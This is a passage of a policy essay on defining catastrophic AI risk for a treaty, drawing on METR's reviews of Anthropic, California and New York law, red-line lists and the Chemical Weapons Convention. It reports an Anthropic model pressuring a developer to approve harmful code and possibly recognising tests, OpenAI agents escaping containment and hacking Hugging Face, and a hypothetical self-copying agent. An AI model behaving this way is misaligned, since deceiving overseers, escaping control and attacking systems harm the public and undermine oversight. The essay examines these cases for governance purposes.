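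A model may behave differently if it detects signs that it is being tested, which can make the results misleading. Anthropic's August report lists as limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. Experts can't always tell afterwards why a model behaved as it did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a British government evaluation in which an Anthropic model pressured a real software developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models had noticed the test.

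Unlike that dispute, a capability threshold concerns what models can do rather than what they tend to do. But testers observe only behaviour and have to infer ability from it.

### What METR could find out at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is probably the best evidence on how well outsiders can check claims about what a model can do. Anthropic cooperated, and both sides understood the technology.

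In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, for reasons including its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. A staff survey falls well short of the "specific, testable observations" called for in British guidance.

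The October review dealt with a different danger, which is that models might act against their developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, not that the safeguards or training were good. Reassurance of this kind is only as reliable as the measurement of the models' ability. They found the company's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing.

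METR had far more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index implied 1.9 times, which fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. So even with a numerical index, two governments could choose different methods and get quite different answers.

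The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

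A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examines whether the models available on July 15 had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, which is close to what a treaty inspector would ask. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had crossed the threshold. Eleven weeks inside a willing company produced no firmer answer, so it is hard to see how sanctions could follow from a threshold of this kind.

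A developer can be very close to a threshold. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. If a treaty restricted any developer whose research had doubled in speed because of AI, a government reading the public report would think that Anthropic was below the threshold. Someone with the private version might think it was about equally likely to be above or below.

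### An inspector from a rival state

An inspector checking a compute threshold needs to know which chips ran, for how long and on what job. To check a capability threshold, an inspector would have to use a company's best model with its safeguards switched off, for long enough to find out what it can do. A Chinese inspector would have to do this with an American company's model in California, and an American inspector with a Chinese company's model in Hangzhou. Anthropic held back evidence in case it helped competitors, and each of these inspectors would be working for a competitor.

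Tests of whether a model can help someone make weapons pose more problems. To judge whether the model's instructions would work, the inspector needs knowledge that governments keep secret, and a successful test gives the inspector better instructions for making a weapon. The inspector also has to establish that the model being tested is the one the company uses, and not a copy trained to do badly at biology.

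Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that rival officials needn't do the testing. Independent testers with deep access could work at each developer for months and give the Parties only their conclusions. METR's November terms show how this could work. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and it took no payment from Anthropic. The reply has some force, because the November team learned things that the October reviewers, who had only one document, could not.

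Hostile states, though, would have to trust the testers without seeing the evidence. Mixed teams might help, like the American and Chinese inspectors who would jointly approve training runs under the MIRI draft. Each side's own people could then tell it "no". The teams could also agree in advance that a finding of "plausible" is enough to require more security or another round of tests, but not to justify punishment.

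Even the best testers can only examine the models they are shown. A state that trains a dangerous model in secret won't submit it for evaluation, so the other Parties would have to go back to looking for chips to find it.

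## Definitions by the scale of harm

A treaty could define catastrophic AI risk by the scale of harm, such as a number of people killed or an amount of damage, rather than by the technology involved. This is called a harm trigger, and the case for it is strong. People want a treaty because they fear mass death, and a clause about mass death makes that purpose explicit. The definition also doesn't depend on how engineers build AI. If they abandon today's methods in ten years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP may mean very little, but a threshold of a thousand deaths will mean the same as it does now. A high enough threshold also excludes biased hiring software, defamation and most other complaints about AI, which should reassure states that expect a narrow treaty to expand.

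California's legislators seem to have agreed that this kind of definition lasts, since SB 53's yearly review of definitions doesn't cover "catastrophic risk".

### What California counts

SB 53, in the copy kept by AGORA, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

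- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

"Foreseeable and material" rules out freak accidents and negligible chances, but SB 53 sets no minimum probability. The figure of 50 refers to the size of the disaster, not the expected number of deaths. The law therefore covers a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people, if that chance is material, but excludes a near-certainty of killing 40. That is reasonable in a law about catastrophe, but the developer makes the first judgement about what is material.

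Deaths and serious injuries count equally, and the law doesn't define a serious injury. Fifty-one badly broken legs might be enough.

Property includes intangible property, but a fall in share prices doesn't count. Without that exception, bad news about a large company could cause more than $1 billion in losses within minutes. The dollar threshold, unlike the number of people, also loses value with inflation. At 3% a year, $1 billion loses half its value in about 23 years, so the definition gradually covers smaller losses. The figure would also be odd for a treaty because economies differ so much in size. $1 billion is more than Tonga produces in a year, but the United States produces that much in less than 20 minutes.

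Because the definition lists specific conduct, large-scale harm alone isn't enough to meet it, which keeps ordinary malfunctions out. If a model sent ambulances to the wrong addresses and 100 people died, the law would probably not apply, since the model didn't help with a weapon, escape anyone's control or do anything resembling murder. More strangely, the definition also appears to exclude a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage if criminals direct the model step by step, because people are supervising it. An earlier version of the bill would have covered a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack.

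That version, from July 2025, also set the threshold at more than 100 people. In its *SB 53* analysis (2025) for the July hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the high number as a way to capture "only the most dire situations". By September the number was 50. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists ways legislators had narrowed the bill to meet objections, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The list omits the change from 100 to 50, which made the definition broader. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

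A plausible explanation is that the number had stopped mattering much. The bill mainly required companies to publish documents and report incidents, and a company's plan for preventing disasters that hurt 100 people would look much like its plan for 50.

New York's RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, set the threshold at 100 or more people. Governor Kathy Hochul had opened negotiations by proposing California's text almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The final version, signed in March 2026, uses California's figure of 50, so New York didn't reach its number by working out how many deaths make a catastrophe.

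### From fifty people to civilisation

Other American definitions are much broader. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, used the term "critical harm". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) sets out the June 2024 version, in which the term covered "mass casualties" from a weapon, and either mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes a model commits on its own. The bill gave no number for mass casualties. It also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, so an unforeseen disaster could still qualify. A court could have decided which harms were comparable, but countries that join a treaty don't automatically have a court to settle their disputes.

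At the other extreme, the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as codified in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It uses a separate term, "existential risk", for human extinction. The act covers pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war as well as new technologies. It required the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of these dangers, which Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* describes as the first of its kind. Experts can use a vague term in an assessment because they face no criminal penalties for interpreting it differently.

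| Text | People | Damage | Must it be a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (June 2024) | "mass casualties" | $500 million | no, related cyberattacks count together |
| RAISE Act, as first signed | 100 or more | $1 billion | not specified |
| SB 53 (July 2025) | more than 100 | over $1 billion | no, a scheme or course of conduct also counts |
| SB 53 as enacted and RAISE Act as amended | more than 50 | over $1 billion | yes |
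| US act of 2022 | human civilisation | no figure | no |

New York lowered its threshold for critical harm to 50 people in the same amendments that removed the most severe consequence of crossing it. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original RAISE Act prohibited companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the amended act dropped this ban.

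A treaty that allows inspections or bans probably needs a threshold higher than 50 casualties. An airliner crash can kill several times as many people, and governments deal with disasters of that size without asking their rivals for help. A threshold of $1 billion in damage is low too. NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine in 2017 that spread worldwide, did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. States that carry out such attacks are unlikely to sign a treaty that defines them as catastrophes.

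Defining catastrophe as harm to civilisation has the opposite problem, because it sets the threshold too high. COVID-19 killed at least seven million people, and it is still debatable whether it set back civilisation. A weapon that killed 200,000 people in one city would presumably not qualify, though a treaty on catastrophe should cover it.

A better threshold might be thousands of deaths, with victims in more than one country. The exact figure would be arbitrary, but the cross-border condition would tie the definition to a main reason for having a treaty. A lower death toll could still trigger a duty to notify other governments.

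The exact threshold matters much less for predicted harm than for harm that has already happened. A model that could help someone start a pandemic might contribute to anywhere from 50 to 50 million deaths, and no forecaster could say whether the toll would be 9,000 or 11,000. A definition based on predicted harm can therefore be precise only to an order of magnitude at best.

### An older treaty with rough numbers

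The ENMOD Convention, which opened for signature in 1977, uses similar thresholds. It bans the hostile use of techniques that alter natural processes, such as changing the weather to flood an enemy. According to a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the ban applies only if the technique damages another Party and has "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. Any one of these three kinds of effect is enough.

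The negotiators wrote "understandings" of what the three words meant. "Widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres. "Long-lasting" means months, or about a season. "Severe" means serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets. The understandings are part of the negotiating record, not the treaty itself, according to *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a page by the UN's disarmament office.

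The understandings were worthwhile because they defined ENMOD's terms with numbers. In the same year, governments adopted a protocol to the Geneva Conventions that forbids "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment in war. ENMOD's wording is nearly identical, but the protocol requires all three conditions rather than any one, and its negotiators took "long-term" to mean decades. Without the understandings, lawyers could have argued that ENMOD's "long-lasting" meant decades too.

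A treaty on AI catastrophe would mainly have to measure deaths, though, and the precedent's understanding of "severe" gives no number of them. It mostly replaces one adjective with two others, whereas the area and the duration have rough magnitudes.

The thresholds have hardly been tested. At the first review conference, in 1984, the Parties noted with satisfaction that none of them had needed the complaint and verification procedures, according to the account at vLex. The rule may have worked, or perhaps nobody had a weapon it covered. Many lawyers think the rule applies only to futuristic techniques.

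UNODA also mentions efforts to clarify the threshold or remove it. One objection to any such threshold is that it seems to permit whatever falls below it. A state whose AI system did serious damage abroad could point out that the damage was below the threshold. An AI treaty could partly answer this objection by stating that other applicable law still covers harm below the threshold.

### Before the harm or after it

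An *ex post* rule applies only once harm has occurred, while an *ex ante* rule applies beforehand. An *ex post* harm trigger is easier to verify than an *ex ante* capability test, because other governments usually don't need to inspect anyone's data centre to learn that thousands of people have died, though they may still disagree about the cause.

A definition that applies only once the harm has occurred comes too late. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread, and if an AI system destroys humanity, no Parties will be left to invoke the treaty. Even Governor Newsom, in his message vetoing California's SB 1047, agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

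An *ex ante* trigger requires a forecast. One government's experts might put the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe at one in a hundred, and another's at one in a hundred thousand. The governments would have no record of past AI catastrophes to settle the question, and each would have reasons to prefer its own estimate. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic without reaching a firm answer to the easier question of whether existing models had crossed a warning threshold. A ban that depended on predicted deaths would be even harder to enforce.

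Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls the general problem an evidence dilemma: acting early may lock in bad policies, and waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease it by making companies produce evidence. The law looks ahead in its definition of catastrophic risk, which large developers must assess and plan for. It mostly looks back in its rules on reporting a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already come to harm:

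- a theft of a model's weights, or other unauthorised access to them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- a loss of control that causes death or injury

The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior. The deception must also show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

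The July version of the bill was much broader. It covered a theft of weights even if no one was hurt, and a loss of control that only damaged property. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had broken out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said that the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold under SB 53's narrower wording. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one.

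On September 18, 2026, amid alarm over such incidents, Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). State agencies had two months to make recommendations on matters including broader incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). California was therefore reconsidering a trigger that applied only after injuries occurred, within a year of the law taking effect.

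Case D, the hypothetical agent that copied itself off its developer's servers, probably wouldn't have to be reported either. Nobody was hurt, so the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer and shown an increase in catastrophic risk.

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 had a better trigger for this purpose. It gave developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as an escape of a model's weights or a model acting without a user's request. An investigator can establish whether an escape happened, and it may happen well before anyone dies. Governments would still argue about whether it had increased the risk, so a treaty would do better to list the reportable events without that condition.

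States have accepted something similar for nuclear power. A convention adopted after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster requires them to notify other states of an accident that has sent, or may send, dangerous radioactive material across a border, even if no one has fallen ill.

### Stating the purpose in one place and sorting in another

A treaty can define the harm to be prevented separately from the models it covers. SB 53 describes the scale of harm that developers must try to prevent, but uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which models are covered. A developer can therefore find out whether the law applies without predicting how many people its model might kill. The developer makes that prediction later, in its own risk assessment.

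But the proxy would miss B, the small biology model, even if B gave the kind of help with weapons that the definition describes. Newsom made this objection to SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. The legislature conceded in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

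A treaty could describe the harm in its opening articles and list the proxies in an annex. The description would still have some legal force, since the usual rules of interpretation require states to read a treaty's terms in light of its purpose. If the annex repeatedly failed to cover models like B, a Party could cite the treaty's purpose as a reason to revise it. Parties could also cite that purpose to oppose a proposal to add ordinary chatbots because of a copyright dispute.

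A treaty could also require the Parties to meet within, say, 30 days of an AI disaster that caused more than a set amount of harm. They would have to reconsider the proxies, even if the system responsible had been below every threshold. Sanctions would depend on the proxies, which inspectors can check, rather than on forecasts.

### One incident at a time

The requirement for a single incident excludes harm that builds up over several smaller ones. Suppose a model that has escaped human oversight carries out ten cyberattacks, each doing $200 million of damage. The total is $2 billion, but no single attack reaches California's threshold. The July version of SB 53 might have covered them as a "scheme, or course of conduct", and SB 1047 would have counted their combined damage if they were related attacks on critical infrastructure.

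The rule is useful because it keeps ordinary harms out of the definition. Without it, a chatbot with a billion users that contributed to one death per ten million users would be linked to 100 deaths, twice California's threshold. Almost any product used that widely might eventually cross the threshold. A treaty that added up every loss connected with AI would soon become a treaty about AI in general.

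The rule also leaves out slow changes, such as people handing more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. That process might be catastrophic without involving any incident. Removing the word "single" wouldn't help much, because the rule would still depend on a casualty threshold, and there might be no deaths to count until it was too late.

For harms that do come as events, drafters can at least define a single incident. After the September 11 attacks, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought in court over whether two planes hitting two towers were one "occurrence" or two. The insurance covered about $3.5 billion per occurrence, and juries reached different verdicts for different insurers, depending on the policy wording. A treaty could treat all the harm that follows from a single plan, or from a single runaway system and its copies,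 as one incident. That definition would group the ten cyberattacks together but not unrelated deaths among a billion users.

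## Lists of prohibited uses and behaviours

A treaty could list prohibited uses of AI and prohibited behaviours by AI systems instead of defining catastrophic risk in general. Campaigners call each item a red line, meaning that the ban applies however large or useful the system is. For example, a rule that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon can be applied without a unit of measurement, and a minister can understand it without a briefing.

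States can also accept a list one item at a time, as they do under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its rules on landmines, incendiary weapons and other arms are in separate protocols. A state can join by accepting just two of them, so a government that objects to one ban doesn't have to reject the rest. The treaty doesn't cover anything that isn't on the list. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they didn't have to define AI first.

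### The Beijing list and the Global Call

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, drew up five red lines in Beijing. In substance, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* holds that no AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
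- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines

The list is narrow, since every item is plausibly connected to catastrophe. But three of the five items concern what a system is "able to" do, so they are in effect capability thresholds, and testers would have the same trouble measuring them. OpenAI's agents probably showed the ability in the fourth item when they hacked Hugging Face, whatever the attack cost. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) suggested that it might already be too late for some of the items.

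The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, has over 300 prominent signatories, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's Pachocki signed it too. They endorsed the idea of having red lines, and the campaign offers its items only as examples. Six concern how people use AI:

- giving AI authority over nuclear launches
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control
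- mass surveillance and social scoring
- passing AI off as a human
- making sexual abuse material or manipulating children
- manipulating whole populations with superhuman persuasion

Its examples of AI behaviour include self-replication and the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Several of these are serious wrongs that have little to do with mass death. A catastrophe treaty that also banned mass surveillance would be much broader and would probably lose some signatures. The campaign points out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have already adopted such a ban, but they did so in a non-binding recommendation.

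Lists like this tend to grow because each supporter has an item to add. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report from one of the Call's organisers, sorts participants' suggestions into seven areas, from loss of control to "human rights & justice". The participants didn't fully agree on the specific lines.

The Call asked governments to reach an agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By early December they had not reached one. Of the listed items, they have done the most formal work on autonomous weapons, and in November they extended their talks on those by two years.

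### Who has to obey

Prohibited uses are things people do with an AI system, such as an officer connecting it to missile controls, while prohibited behaviours are things the system itself does, such as copying itself to another server or deceiving its overseers. A ban on a use binds the user, and the developer may not know the use is happening. Governments have to turn a ban on a behaviour into a duty on the developer, because they cannot fine or imprison a program.

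It is unclear what that duty should be, because no developer can guarantee that a system will never misbehave. IDAIS would put the burden of proof on developers. A later statement from the same dialogues, in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require them to show their own country's authorities that their systems won't cross the lines. This is sensible, but it relies on capability tests, which would be least trustworthy for the line on deception.

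Of the four invented cases, a list of behaviours works best for D, the agent that copied itself off its developer's servers. D plainly crossed the first Beijing line, which can be established without counting operations or casualties. For B, the biology model, a ban on using AI to design weapons would apply only when somebody tried it, whereas the Beijing line on weapons would bind B's developer from the start if B can give substantial help. Neither ban would apply to A, which has shown no dangerous ability.

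### One-line bans in European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits eight practices. None of them is catastrophic, but a treaty's list of prohibited uses would have much the same drafting problems when lawyers had to apply it.

One item bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime listed in an annex. They normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first. The ban covers only "real-time" identification, and different rules apply when police search recorded footage later.

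Another item bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance on Article 5, published two days after the bans took effect in February 2025, runs to more than 100 pages. Under this guidance, the item prohibits a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but not its customers'. It also doesn't cover software that guesses a worker's mood from typed messages, because text isn't biometric data, though few people would work that out from the ban itself.

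A treaty's red lines would need exceptions too. Vaccine researchers may need help with dangerous pathogens, and companies attack their own networks to find weaknesses. Safety researchers sometimes have to let a model try to copy itself to learn whether it can. A state accused of crossing a red line could claim that one of these exceptions applied. The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which a treaty on catastrophic risk can hardly do.

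### Blinding lasers

The CCW's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is an encouraging precedent. States adopted it in October 1995, when a Chinese company was already marketing such a weapon but no army had deployed one widely. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It defines permanent blindness as eyesight worse than 20/200, measured with both eyes, with no prospect of recovery.

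The words "specifically designed" keep the ban on blinding lasers narrow. A laser built to burn out a tank's sights is legal, even if it blinds the gunner looking through them. The protocol explicitly excludes blinding that is a side effect of legitimate military use, though states must take feasible precautions against it. Armies could therefore keep their rangefinders and target designators, which probably made the ban much easier to accept. However, an accuser has to show what the designers intended, and the protocol provides no inspectors to investigate this.

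An AI treaty that copied the phrase "specifically designed" would leave out most of what matters, because a general-purpose model isn't specifically designed for anything, and a company might have built B to discover medicines.

### Autonomous weapons

Members of the same convention have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and their experts chose the opposite approach on this point. According to Article 36 (2024), a British campaign group, the experts' working text in July 2024 described a weapon system that can select and engage a target without further human involvement once activated. By December 2025, the expert group's draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can also identify the target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* lists other edits from that round, which changed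 "user" to "operator" and "death" to "loss of life", and removed text defining "lethal".

The group adopted its final wording in September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries supported it. The wording covers weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's design purpose or primary function: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing."

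A state can't escape this definition by calling its weapon defensive. But EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that the definition may cover far more than weapons. Modern armies connect many sensors and computers in networks, and any of them might count as a component because it could contribute to an attack. The older phrase, "functionally integrated", excluded, for example, a weather station that helps a missile battery but isn't needed to fire it. It is less clear whether "operating together" excludes it too.

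The definition is too narrow in another way. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that an earlier draft wouldn't cover AI that recommends targets to people, which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The final wording seems to have the same gap, because a system is outside the definition if a human approves each strike, even if that person barely glances at the screen.

The chair also had to make finer distinctions. A weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, such as enemy tanks, is covered, but one that soldiers send against a particular formation they have picked out seems not to be. An observer watching the explosion couldn't tell whether the weapon or the soldiers had chosen the target.

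The ICRC (2026) nevertheless called the draft definition workable and urged states not to narrow it. States could agree on it partly because it didn't yet commit them to anything. Turkey stated for the record that the text created no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

Countries stopped agreeing when the talks turned to obligations. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 Parties can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night from the perspective of the treaty's supporters. At about 2:00, the text still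 included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The Parties now have until 2028 to draw up an instrument, and they left open whether it will be binding. So a usable definition has not produced a ban. Timing is probably part of the reason. Few armies had anything to lose from a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, but the leading military powers are now developing autonomous weapons. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said some drones able to strike on their own had already been deployed, though not yet widely.

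If that is right, the easiest red lines to agree on in an AI treaty are those that would require governments to give up the least. No general wants an AI system that deceives its operators or copies itself without permission, but many would like one that can break into an enemy's networks.

### Gaps in the list, and uses nobody can see

A list, like a clause that names abilities, covers only what its drafters thought of. The Future Society's seven areas include autonomous control of critical infrastructure, which was missing from the Beijing scientists' list less than two years earlier.

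A treaty can add a catch-all clause to cover what its list omits. The experts' December 2025 draft has one, based on an 1899 formula under which the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants where no treaty applies. This stops a state from arguing that whatever the treaty omits must be lawful, but two hostile governments would rarely agree on what public conscience forbids. A stronger catch-all would ban everything of a certain kind unless it served a permitted purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but states would then lose the assurance that the treaty affects only what it lists.

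The other reply is that states can extend the list. IDAIS called its own list "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it, and the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether Article 5 needs changing. The laser protocol was added 15 years after the original convention. But extending a list works only if the amendment procedure allows it. At the November conference, a majority wanted another addition and couldn't get it.

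The more serious weakness of such lists is that compliance is hard to verify, and extending the list does not change this. A data centre where someone is designing a pathogen looks much like one where someone is designing a vaccine, and the same model may be doing both. MegaSyn, for instance, could design either drugs or poisons. No nuclear power will let foreign inspectors read its launch software to confirm that a human still decides whether to launch.

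Bans on behaviour are a little easier to check. A treaty could require developers to keep logs of what their agents do and to report any that copy themselves, and inspectors could compare the logs with records from the companies that rent out servers. If an agent like D spent a week on somebody else's machines, it would probably leave a trace, possibly in the billing records.

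## Purpose-based definitions on the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which nearly every state has joined, avoids the gaps in a list of prohibited uses by banning all toxic chemicals except those intended for a permitted purpose. Specialists call this rule a general-purpose criterion, though the treaty does not use the phrase. The rule works well for new chemicals but would work less well for AI, because the number of copies of a model, unlike the quantity of a chemical, is poor evidence of its purpose, and because a developer can cause a disaster without intending any harm.

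### How the chemical definition works

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?* that poison in a bomb or shell is only a small part of what the treaty prohibits. In the OPCW's published text, Article II(1)(a) counts toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons themselves, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only if their "types and quantities" are consistent with those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin.

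Article II(9) lists the permitted purposes:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that have nothing to do with chemical weapons and don't use toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine, and an army can use a poisonous rocket propellant, because the army uses it for thrust. But a barrel of chlorine that a helicopter drops on a town is a chemical weapon. In a SIPRI brief (2025), Marc-Michael Blum lists chlorine and sarin among the chemicals that the Syrian government used repeatedly in its civil war.

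The condition about types and quantities gives inspectors evidence of intent. A laboratory that says it tests gas masks can justify a few grams of sarin. Half a tonne would be evidence of a weapons purpose, even without documents showing plans for war.

### What the schedules do

An annex to the convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Under Article II, these schedules identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures"; they do not define chemical weapons. They determine what states must declare and which sites inspectors visit.

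Schedule 1 contains chemicals such as sarin that have little or no peaceful use. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows a state to have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year. Most production must take place at a single small facility, in vessels of no more than 100 litres. Other approved facilities can make up to 10 kg a year. Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year for research or medicine don't have to declare their production.

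Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which manufacturers use to make plastics and armies used as a weapon in the First World War. States declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of one of these chemicals a year. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, inspectors choose sites at random, with some weighting, from those that make more than 200 tonnes. Schedule 2 lies between Schedules 1 and 3, and the Federation of American Scientists reproduces its inspection limits.

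| Chemicals | Annual amount that triggers a declaration | Annual amount that triggers inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | any, except under 100 g at a research or medical laboratory | the same |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

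The last row covers factories that make no scheduled chemicals. Its declaration limits come from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. Phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine matter because many chemical weapons contain them. Sarin, for example, contains both phosphorus and fluorine, so a plant that handles such compounds might be able to switch to making it.

A state that stockpiles chlorine for war violates the convention, even though chlorine is not on any of its schedules. The nerve agent used to poison Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 was also unlisted at the time, but the convention already banned it as a weapon. The parties later added its family to Schedule 1. A plant that makes an unlisted chemical can count as a chemical weapons production facility if the chemical could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year.

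An out-of-date schedule therefore weakens the inspections but leaves the ban intact. This is the convention's main attraction as a template for an AI treaty. By contrast, under a treaty that bans only training above 10^24 FLOP, a dangerous model that needs 10^23 FLOP is legal until the Parties change the threshold.

### Chemicals that an AI designs

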